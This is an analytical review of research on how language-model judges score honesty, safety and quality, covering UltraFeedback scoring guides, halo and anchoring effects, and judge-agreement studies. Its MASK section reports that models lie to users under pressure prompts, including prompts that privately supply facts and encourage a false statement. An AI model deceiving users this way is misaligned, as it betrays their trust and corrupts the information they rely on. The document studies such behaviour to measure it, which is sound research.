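Suppose a model asked about a limit answers "eight" in only six out of ten neutral conversations, then tells a user that the limit is "definitely eight". The reply is correct and matches the model's most common answer, but it overstates the model's confidence.

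A judge that uses correctness as a substitute for honesty can misjudge many replies. Suppose 100 replies contain 70 honest correct answers, 20 honest mistakes, eight lies that are false and two lies that happen to be true. A judge that treats every false reply as dishonest would flag 28 replies, including the 20 honest mistakes, and miss the two lies that happen to be true. Honesty and correctness correlate at only 0.39 in this set, but the judge's scores for them would correlate perfectly. Using correctness this way works better for models that know most of the answers, because their false replies are more likely to be lies.

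### What GPT-4's honesty scores measured

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset first released in 2023. GPT-4 scored about 256,000 answers from 17 models on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received four answers to the same instruction at once, scored each from 1 to 5 and gave a reason for each score.

The dataset's general definitions of truthfulness and honesty are different. A truthful answer agrees with the instruction and with real-world knowledge, and doesn't contradict itself. An honest model knows what it does and doesn't know, and expresses uncertainty accordingly. But the detailed scoring guides make the two traits much more similar. The table shows the main levels of the honesty guide as it appears in Argilla's *ultrafeedback* library code, which follows the dataset's prompt template.

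| Reply | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 5 |
| Correct but unsure | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 3 |
| Entirely wrong and unsure | 2 |
| Entirely wrong and confident | 1 |

Correctness matters much more than confidence in this guide. Changing a reply from wrong to correct adds two points if it sounds unsure and four if it sounds confident, while changing its confidence moves the score by only one point. A sincere mistake therefore gets the lowest score if it sounds confident, and a confident lie that happens to be true gets the highest. If half the answers were correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones sounded unsure, the honesty scores from a judge that followed the guide perfectly would correlate at 0.95 with correctness, even without a halo effect.

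The guide can also reward overconfidence. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected honesty scores are:

confident answer: 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

unsure answer: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

"I don't know": 3

All three expected scores equal 3 when *p* is 0.5. The confident answer scores highest when *p* is above 0.5 and "I don't know" scores highest when it is below, so answering while admitting doubt is never the best choice. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 3.4 if it sounds certain and 3.2 if it admits its doubt. The guide also gives 5 to a mostly correct answer that precisely flags its possible errors, but that doesn't help with a question that has a single right answer.

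The guides for the other traits overlap too. Under the helpfulness guide, severely incorrect answers get the lowest score, however comprehensive they are. The truthfulness guide counts departures from the instruction as a kind of hallucination, so an answer that ignores the instruction can lose points for both truthfulness and instruction following. This probably explains some of the 0.63 correlation between those two scores that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) report for the whole dataset in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*.

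*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) provides a related measure by comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt and counting how often GPT-4's scores for two traits favoured different answers, leaving out ties. Scores for honesty and helpfulness disagreed in 18.1% of pairs, compared with 19.2% for truthfulness and helpfulness and 16.4% for instruction following and helpfulness. By this measure, honesty was about as distinct from helpfulness as the other two traits were.

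If the differences between paired scores followed a normal distribution, a disagreement rate of 18.1% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.84. The real correlation is probably lower, because leaving out ties removes the closest comparisons. Tsoi and Dönmez also report correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between helpfulness and the other three traits, but these come from a separate reward model that scored new answers, not from GPT-4.

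That reward model's scores seem to have depended on form as well as content. When Tsoi and Dönmez prevented their trained models from repeating themselves, its scores for both traits in each pair rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The new answers may also have contained fewer errors, so this doesn't isolate a halo effect. But it shows that a fault in how models generate text can lower a supposed honesty score.

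None of these figures directly compares honesty with truthfulness. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) offers indirect evidence. It reports that reward models trained on UltraFeedback separated honesty from truthfulness less clearly than they separated either from helpfulness, and suggests that honesty and truthfulness are similar in meaning.

GPT-4 is now many generations old, but newer projects still use UltraFeedback's prompts and scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, takes all its prompts from UltraFeedback. Its appendix swaps the original's honesty and truthfulness instructions, printing the one about admitting uncertainty under "truthfulness" and the one about sticking to facts under "honesty". This may only be a labelling mistake, but it shows how easily the two can be confused.

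*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2026) counts an UltraFeedback answer as correct if it scored 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. This is legitimate for the paper's purpose, because it defines correctness broadly, as having whatever properties a user wants. But it would be a mistake to treat the same scores as evidence of honesty independent of correctness.

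The word "honest" can also cover safety. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares answers to a question about scanning files for credit card numbers. It credits the "honest" part of its model with avoiding a programming mistake and warning the user not to store sensitive data. Avoiding the mistake concerns correctness and the warning concerns harmlessness, but neither shows what the model believed.

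### When an answer sounds unsure

Researchers can test whether expressed confidence affects a judge's correctness grades by adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure" to an answer without changing its content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o added the phrases, and people checked the answers' correctness and made the wording more natural. Five judges then graded each answer as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer for comparison.

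The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers as correct, with and without an expression of uncertainty.

| Judge | Correct answers, unchanged | Correct answers, unsure | Wrong answers, unchanged | Wrong answers, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
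| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they sounded unsure, even though it had the reference answer. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers was 19 points lower when they sounded unsure. Both judges also rejected more of the wrong answers when they sounded unsure, so a test that used only wrong answers would have made this bias look like an improvement. The unsure wording hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

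The judges were not simply rewarding confidence, because phrases that expressed certainty also tended to lower acceptance of correct answers, though usually by much less. Some of these phrases were awkward, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", so the judges may partly have been reacting to unnatural writing.

Unsure wording affected people much less than it affected GPT-4o. Nine people judged different versions of the same 100 answers, three to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the unchanged answers and 87.0% on the unsure ones, while GPT-4o's accuracy over the full set of correct and wrong answers fell by about 10 points. A sample of 100 answers may be too small to detect a slight effect on people, but it would probably reveal one that large.

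The effect also appeared when judges chose between a correct answer and a wrong one. When only the correct answer expressed uncertainty, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it picked the wrong answer more often than the right one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 93.3% to 88.3%. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from two GPT models, and adding uncertainty to the stronger model's answers cut its win rate from 58.6% to 22.8%. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it not to express uncertainty.

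These results show that confidence can distort correctness scores, but they don't show how well judges score honesty. The researchers chose the phrases by how often models use them, not by how sure the answering model was. Adding "I'm not sure" to an answer the model was sure of makes the answer less honest. A judge of honesty might therefore be right to lower the answer's score, but it would need information about the model's real confidence.

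Judges may also miss changes in confidence when confidence is what they are supposed to assess. In the experiment on scientific claims described earlier, judges missed about three quarters of the edits that made a claim too strong, for instance by removing a hedge. The two experiments used different judges and texts, so they can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that a judge can overreact to uncertainty when scoring correctness and still be poor at checking whether confidence is justified.

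All five judges in the uncertainty experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Larger judges were generally less affected, but GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on factual questions, so a newer judge isn't necessarily more robust.

### Finding out what the model believes first

MASK avoids the problem by not asking a judge to score honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues ask the tested model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the model's replies are inconsistent, the researchers record that it has no belief. They also give the model a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to say something false.

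A judge then identifies the position each reply takes on the proposition. A program compares the pressured statement with the belief, and compares the belief with the truth to measure accuracy. The researchers chose this method because asking a judge to compare the replies directly was unreliable. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their results matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases.

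Models often lied under pressure. Among the ten models with published lie rates, Grok 2 had the highest, at 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest, at 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases. Highly capable models tended to answer more than 70% of the neutral questions accurately, so ignorance can't explain most of their false statements.

Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for honesty when comparing models. The correlations with training compute given earlier were 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. If both cover the same models, the rank correlation between accuracy and honesty must be between −0.91 and −0.13, so ranking models by accuracy would tend to put the less honest ones first.

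Part of this negative relation may come from how MASK calculates its score. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive replies and cases with no consistent belief raise it. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If the smaller model has a belief in 60% of cases and the larger one in 90%, their lie rates will be 30% and 45%, and the larger model will score lower only because it has a belief in more cases. Reporting the lie rate among cases with a consistent belief would remove this difference, although evasive replies would still need to be counted separately.

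MASK also covers only part of honesty. It counts explicit false statements but not misleading omissions, and it relies on the scenario to establish an intent to deceive. It doesn't measure whether a model expresses the right amount of confidence, so a model could do well on MASK and still present every guess as a certainty. Confidence is central to other definitions of honesty. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines honesty as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence.

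Later papers have used MASK to test ways of making models more honest. One of them, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, including pressure to invent statistics and to repeat an earlier falsehood. In another, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. This kind doesn't require neutral questions, because the prompt shows what the model had been told.

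### Which scores can be read as honesty

| Published score | What it mainly measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | Correctness, including faithfulness to the instruction | The model's belief and confidence |
| UltraFeedback honesty | Correctness, adjusted slightly for expressed confidence | The model's belief and actual confidence |
| MASK accuracy | Correctness of the model's beliefs | What the model says under pressure |
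| MASK honesty | Avoiding explicit lies under pressure | Omissions and expressed confidence |

Only the MASK honesty score can be read as a measure of honesty, and only in the narrow sense of not lying. A score's name does not reliably show what it measures. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models gave "accurate and factual information", which is a definition of correctness.

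To score honesty properly, a judge would need the model's answers to neutral versions of the question, as well as any system prompt or earlier messages. It would also need a measure of the model's confidence, such as how often it gives the same answer. If a model says "eight" in 19 out of 20 neutral conversations and "sixteen" to an insistent user, the judge has good evidence of a lie. If it says "eight" in only 11 of the 20, telling a user "definitely eight" overstates its confidence. But consistency is an imperfect measure because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Checking whether the model's confidence is justified requires many questions with known answers.

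A researcher could then test whether the judge separates the two traits by keeping the reply fixed and changing the information that comes with it. Changing the record of the model's beliefs should affect only the honesty score, and changing the reference answer should affect only the correctness score.

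## What do judge-agreement studies show about safety as a separate trait?

Agreement studies show how consistently judges score safety, but very little about whether their safety scores differ from their quality scores. Checking whether two judges give the same safety score fills one cell of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske's tests of discriminant validity also need the cells that compare safety with other traits, which are usually missing. The published figures set limits on a few of the missing values.

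### Six judges and six criteria

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six models judged GPT-4o mini's replies to 356 requests. The judges included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini itself. Three hundred of the requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions such as a credit score, and the other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply in a single response. The table shows how well they agreed with one another on the English replies.

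| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Helpful | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Refuses | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Includes warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha. On advice, the judges agreed about safety no better than chance would predict. On violent content they agreed fairly well, though less than on whether the reply was a refusal, which anyone can see from the text. The other five languages in the study show the same contrast, with alphas for safety between −0.04 and −0.01 on advice and between 0.42 and 0.61 on violent content. (The published advice figures for French and Farsi are identical on every criterion, which is probably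 a copying error.)

Six judges scoring six criteria produce 36 sets of scores, with 630 correlations between them. The agreement figures summarise the 90 correlations between different judges' scores on the same criterion. The main results include none of the other 540, which compare scores on different criteria. The study also has no human labels.

The table contains a little evidence that the judges distinguished between the criteria. If each judge had repeated one verdict for all six, alpha would be the same in every row. On violent content it ranges from 0.03 to 0.90, so the judges did more than that. But a judge could still form a single impression of each reply and set a different cut-off for each criterion, for example by requiring a much better reply to count as culturally sensitive than to count as safe.

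The figures also limit how closely safety could correlate with refusal. If raw agreement is the average over pairs of judges, raw agreement and alpha together imply how often the judges gave each label. On violent content, they called about 89% of the replies safe and no more than about two thirds refusals. In at least a fifth of their verdicts, they called a reply safe without calling it a refusal, so they weren't treating the two as synonyms. Because they called replies safe so much more often than they called them refusals, the two labels can't correlate above about 0.5. Even a judge with a severe halo effect would stay below that limit, so it isn't evidence against halo.

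### High agreement, low alpha

Raw agreement is easy to achieve when almost every reply gets the same label. On advice, the judges agreed 99.8% of the time about whether a reply was a refusal, with an alpha of 0.40. Together, these figures imply that the judges said "yes" only a handful of times in about 1,800 verdicts. The agreement is high mainly because GPT-4o mini hardly ever refused to give advice, and the alpha depends on too few cases to be informative.

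The researchers also tested each judge against itself to fill in the matrix's reliability cells. They translated every request and reply into five languages and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice reply in ten ways. Command A's safety labels for the rewritten replies matched 98.4% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.08 because it called almost every reply safe.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw consistency across translations of the advice replies, at 80.0%, but the highest alpha, at 0.58. It called most of the advice unsafe and explained that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o mini gave every one of its own advice replies the same safety label in all six languages, so its raw consistency was perfect, but its alpha is undefined because the labels didn't vary. Correlations with its safety scores on these replies are undefined for the same reason, so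 those cells in the matrix would be blank even if the researchers published everything.

Haiku's stricter standard could account for most of the disagreement about advice. If the other five judges had called every reply safe and Haiku had called 79% unsafe, raw agreement would be 74%, as in the study, and alpha would be −0.15, even lower than the published −0.04. So despite an alpha near zero, the judges may have been applying different policies quite consistently rather than guessing. A company that wants a judge therefore needs to choose the policy first.

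Differences in policy don't explain all of the inconsistency. In a sample of Gemini's English and Hindi verdicts, the researchers found a reply that Gemini had called unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but safe in English, where the warnings were also missing. In other cases, Gemini described a safety problem under "helpfulness" or "warnings" and still labelled the reply safe. This is almost the opposite of halo, because the judge identified a safety fault but didn't count it in the safety score.

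The rewritten replies are an imperfect test of reliability because some of the ten versions were meant to sound more cautious or more enthusiastic. A cautious version of financial advice may be safer, so a judge that changed its verdict between these versions could have been right.

### Experts and judges on mental health replies

A second study, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies from language models. Three people with psychiatric training and four language model judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, including safety and helpfulness.

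The researchers averaged each model's scores before comparing judges with experts. They report a form of the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when a judge's averages rise and fall exactly as the experts' do. They don't report correlations between attributes, so the last column of the table shows correlations calculated from the experts' published averages for the nine models.

| Attribute | Consistency between judges and experts | Experts' own ratings: correlation with safety |
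|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | – |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.97 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 0.97 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.90 |
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 0.84 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.81 |

The experts' safety ratings were more closely related to their own ratings for every other attribute than to any judge's safety scores. That looks like a clear failure by Campbell and Fiske's standard. Badawi and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet automate safety ratings reliably in this field.

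That conclusion may be too harsh, because this form of the intraclass correlation also falls when a judge uses a narrower range of scores than the experts. For one judge and one set of expert ratings, it equals:

2 × covariance / (judge's variance + experts' variance)

A judge could rank all the models correctly, with perfectly proportional gaps between them, and still get a low consistency value. If its averages varied an eighth as much as the experts' averages, the value would be 0.25, close to o4-mini's 0.26 for safety. This is plausible because o4-mini's average safety score was 4.97 out of 5, which left almost no room for differences between models. The experts' averages also varied least for safety, from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.20 to 4.72 for helpfulness. Relevance and understanding, the attributes with the next smallest variation, also had some of the lowest consistency. An ordinary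 correlation would show how much of the low consistency is due to the narrow range of scores.

The experts' correlation of 0.84 between safety and helpfulness is uncertain too. With nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.97. Most of the separation comes from Qwen2.5 7B, which the experts considered about average in helpfulness but second-worst in safety. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.97.

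The experts' scores may also reflect a halo effect. Reviewing all ten replies in a conversation took them 5 to 10 minutes, or four to nine seconds per score. The total of 80 to 170 hours is roughly enough to review each conversation once, so most replies probably have scores from only one expert. Without a second expert's scores for the same replies, the study can't show how much of the correlation between safety and helpfulness comes from halo. The correlations are also based on model averages, which can hide how well a rater separates the traits in a single reply.

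### Safety scores in other medical studies

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges varied widely in how well they matched experts on safety. DeepSeek-R1's scores correlated with experts' at 0.94 on the behaviour part of a psychosocial safety guide. GPT-4o's scores correlated with experts' at only 0.48 on counselling replies scored for five kinds of safety. The texts, guides and experts all differed, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 is the better judge.

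Some of the highest agreement figures combine safety with another trait. In a study of lung cancer care, a panel of three judges agreed with experts on 90% of items about the adequacy and safety of answers. A combined figure like this can be high even if the judges often get safety wrong, as the misspelt and dangerous paracetamol answers showed.

Agreement rates also depend on which expert opinion the judge is compared with. In another study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easier than matching the majority, particularly on questions where the experts disagree.

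Li and colleagues also report that judges mistake good presentation for substance. Judges rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, and took clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for professional credibility. Such confusion would raise the correlations between criteria, but the review compares agreement figures for each task and gives no correlations between safety and quality.

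### Earlier safety datasets

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 sets of human judgments, several about safety. The table gives Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o and its range across the six models that nearly always gave usable responses.

| Dataset | What people labelled | GPT-4o | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot replies | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 |
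| DICES-350, crowdworkers | Safety of chatbot replies | −0.22 | −0.22 to −0.02 |
| DICES-350, experts | Safety of chatbot replies | −0.20 | −0.20 to 0.01 |
| Medical-safety | Seriousness of medical questions, risk level of answers | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| ToxicChat | Toxicity and attempted jailbreaks in users' prompts | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.49 |

Only the DICES rows clearly measure the harmlessness of chatbot replies. ToxicChat is about what users wrote. Medical-safety sorts answers by type, from non-medical to diagnosis or treatment, so a correct diagnosis could get the highest risk label without being harmful.

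The researchers give two reasons for the low results. On Medical-safety, many models refused to choose a label, and the researchers replaced those refusals with random labels. On DICES, models tended to choose "Unsafe" or "Unsure" over "Safe". But a general tendency to choose one label would only pull kappa towards zero. GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 means it matched people's labels less often than chance, which would happen if, for example, it tended to say "Unsafe" about the replies people considered safe and "Unsure" about the others. Explaining safety more fully in the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 70B's kappa with the experts from −0.13 to −0.36.

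People also disagreed about safety. On the two DICES sets with several crowdworkers' labels, one person's labels matched the group's combined labels with a kappa of only 0.27 to 0.32. Bavaresco and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the best a model could do. The models did badly even by that standard. But a judge that did as well as a typical person would still score well below the 0.74 that people reached when judging whether summaries were factually consistent.

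The collection includes many quality ratings, such as coherence and fluency, but they cover different texts from the safety ratings. Using more judges or better prompts would therefore not fill the missing cells.

### Repeating a verdict is not enough

Reliability is the easiest part of the matrix to fill, but it can be misleading. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies, including several released in early 2026, on three sets of answer pairs. When they repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but its choices depended heavily on which answer came first. Over both orders, an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, and Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a gap of 12.5 points.

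A bias like this can repeat perfectly when the researcher reruns the comparison with the answers in the same order. Similarly, a judge that treats every polished answer as safe could produce highly reliable safety scores. A researcher would discover the problem only by comparing those scores with the judge's quality scores or with an independent measure of safety.

Performance on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which checks whether the judge picks the objectively correct answer. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may therefore be poor at finding errors, including dangerous ones.

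Norman and colleagues emphasise the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which was at least 33.8 points for every judge on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's verdicts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but at that level 84.9% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The most likely explanation for the lower kappa is that it includes the pairs that people called ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Much of the gap may therefore come from comparing two different sets of pairs.

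The judges gave only one overall verdict on each pair, so the study has no separate traits to compare. One of the three benchmarks, RewardBench, has a safety section, but the published figures combine it with the rest.

### When judges agree for the wrong reasons

Agreement between judges is usually a good sign only if it comes from the answers' real qualities. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges rated each answer for task quality, which has verifiable requirements, and for linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The study then compared the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

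| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judges' agreement not shared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 30% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 66% |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with one another as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A simple model gives the last column. Suppose that people agree because they share one view of quality, and that judges agree partly because they follow that view and partly because of something else they share. The part of the judges' agreement that follows people's view is then:

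(judge–person correlation)² / person–person correlation

For linguistic acceptability, this is 0.207² / 0.357, or 0.12. The judges' total agreement was 0.356, so about two thirds of it came from something people did not share.

That "something" may not be an error, since judges might notice a hallucination that all three people miss. In a separate set of health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges focused on medical completeness, while people gave more weight to affordability and emotional reassurance. Someone who wants to predict what the community values should regard this as bias, but a doctor checking for missing warnings might prefer the judges' scores.

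Using more judges reduces random errors but not the errors the judges share. For linguistic acceptability, a single judge correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people. An unlimited number of similar judges would reach an estimated 0.40, still slightly below the 0.43 for a third person. For task quality, two judges were enough to match a person. The gap for linguistic acceptability is small and depends on an extrapolation from five judges, but the comparison favours the judges because it compares an average of many judges with one person.

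Choosing judges from different companies may not help much either. In the health data, the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Judges also did not favour answers from their own model families, although Li and colleagues warn that a judge can overlook errors in such answers because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote them.

Judges can share mistakes about safety too, such as the preference for apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found. Mukherjee and colleagues did not score safety separately, so they can't show how much of judges' agreement on safety comes from such mistakes. They mention safety only in the instructions for choosing the better of two health answers, alongside clarity, helpfulness and accuracy. On those choices, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people.

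The health data also contain indirect evidence of halo. The researchers counted how many independent dimensions they needed to explain 95% of the variation in scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They needed all four for people's scores, but three or fewer for 11 of the 14 untrained judges. If all four scores varied equally and every pair were equally correlated, three dimensions would be enough only if the correlations were at least 0.80. But people's scores may require more dimensions simply because they contain more random error, and a judge's scores may require fewer if the judge gives almost every answer the same score on one criterion.

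### Which cells are missing?

The table shows what each study contributes to the matrix. "Same-trait" cells compare different raters' scores for one trait, and "cross-trait" cells compare scores for different traits.

| Study | Traits | Methods | Cells it reports | Missing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* | Safety, helpfulness and four others | Six judges | Reliability; same-trait between judges | All cross-trait cells; all human cells |
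| Badawi and colleagues | Safety, helpfulness and five others | Four judges, experts | Same-trait between judges and experts; cross-trait for experts, from model averages | Reliability; same-trait between judges; all cross-trait cells that involve judges |
| Li and colleagues | Vary by study | Judges and experts | Same-trait, sometimes with traits combined | Cross-trait |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | Safety and quality, on different texts | 11 judges, people | Same-trait between judges and people | Cross-trait between safety and quality |
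| Norman and colleagues | One overall verdict | 21 judges, reference labels | Reliability; agreement with labels | Cross-trait, which one verdict cannot provide |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Quality and hallucinations, no safety score | Up to 42 judges, people | Same-trait for every pairing of judges and people | All safety cells; cross-trait, except for the count of dimensions |

Badawi and colleagues' MentalAlign-70k ratings come closest to a full matrix of correlations. Four judges and the experts score each reply on seven attributes, and pairing the resulting 35 scores gives 595 correlations. The paper reports 28 judge–expert comparisons, all based on model averages. If the files keep the scores for each reply, a reader could calculate all 595 correlations from about 10,000 replies, enough to estimate a correlation of 0.50 to within about 0.015.

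The most useful test would compare a judge's safety scores with expert ratings of both safety and helpfulness. If the judge measures safety separately, its scores should follow the experts' safety ratings more closely than their helpfulness ratings. Subtracting each model's average from the scores and ratings first would show whether this holds for individual replies or only for differences between models.

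Even this matrix would lack reliability estimates, because each judge apparently scored each reply only once. Separating the experts' halo effect from true covariance would also require a second expert's scores for the same replies. And because most of the replies were safe, with average safety ratings above 4.4 for every model, the matrix would provide little evidence of how judges score replies that are well written but dangerous.

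The other datasets would fill different parts of the matrix. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* states that its data will be released once a venue accepts the paper. Those data would allow a full matrix for six judges and cover some replies to harmful requests, but they include no human ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues have released the judges' scores along with separate scores from three people. These would allow a much better test of human halo, but only for quality and hallucinations. None of these datasets has a separate honesty score, so a matrix of harmlessness, honesty and capability would need new ratings.

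## Does scoring each criterion separately reduce halo?

Scoring each criterion in a separate request probably reduces halo, at least in essay scoring, but tests so far don't show that it makes the scores more accurate. When a judge scores every criterion in one reply, the earlier scores can influence the later ones. Separate requests remove that influence, but the judge's general impression of the answer can still affect every score.

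### How one score influences the next

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, and each piece depends on everything before it. If a judge scores capability and then harmlessness in one reply, the probability of a particular pair of scores is:

P(capability score | answer) × P(harmlessness score | answer, capability score)

With separate requests, the second term becomes P(harmlessness score | answer). This matters for an answer like the fluent reply with the dangerous paracetamol dose, because a judge that has just written a 4 for capability may be less likely to write a 1 for harmlessness.

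Based on the formula, a researcher could also detect this influence, called anchoring, by having the judge score the same answer many times. The answer doesn't change, so any correlation between the two scores across runs must come from the judge. Separate requests should bring that correlation to zero. Across different answers, the scores can still correlate, either because the traits themselves are correlated or because each answer makes the same impression every time the judge reads it.

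*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found signs of anchoring in models that are now many generations old. GPT-4 scored news summaries from the SummEval dataset for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores.

The gap exaggerates GPT-4's halo, because the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, which left little variation to correlate. But GPT-4's correlation of 0.979 is suspiciously high even without the comparison. When GPT-4 scored the same summaries repeatedly, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.587. If the settings were similar, scores for different qualities could hardly correlate much above that level unless the two scores in each reply shared errors, as they would if GPT-4 based one on the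 other.

Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence to different positions in the reply, this time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. This is better evidence of anchoring because only the order changed, but the decline is small and not quite steady. When all the scores must come in one reply, asking for harmlessness first may be an easy precaution. The Arena-Hard prompt that produced the "factor collapse" described earlier puts safety third, after correctness and completeness.

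Newer judges are also influenced by a score in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score" picked at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in that condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

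On one combination of judge and task, the researchers tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and warning the judge to disregard the added information. Neither of these simple remedies reduced the effect. This casts some doubt on instructions such as "do not mix criteria", which the Arena-Hard prompt included.

However, the prior score in this experiment was an overall score for an earlier attempt, not a score on another criterion. In a closer analysis of a few cases, its exact value made little difference within the low range tested. The judges may have been reacting mainly to being told that an earlier attempt had failed.

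### Essay scores and model rankings

Sunkavalli tested separate requests directly in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit that found no clear evidence of more halo in judges than in trained people. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate request for each of the five competencies. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo.

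Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study's plan and calls it exploratory. Noise could explain part of the drop. The 3,750 extra requests produced one score per judge, essay and competency, whereas the main study had three. If the comparison used averages of those three, the new scores were noisier, and noise lowers correlations. But noise alone would have had to nearly double the residuals' variance to halve the correlation, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

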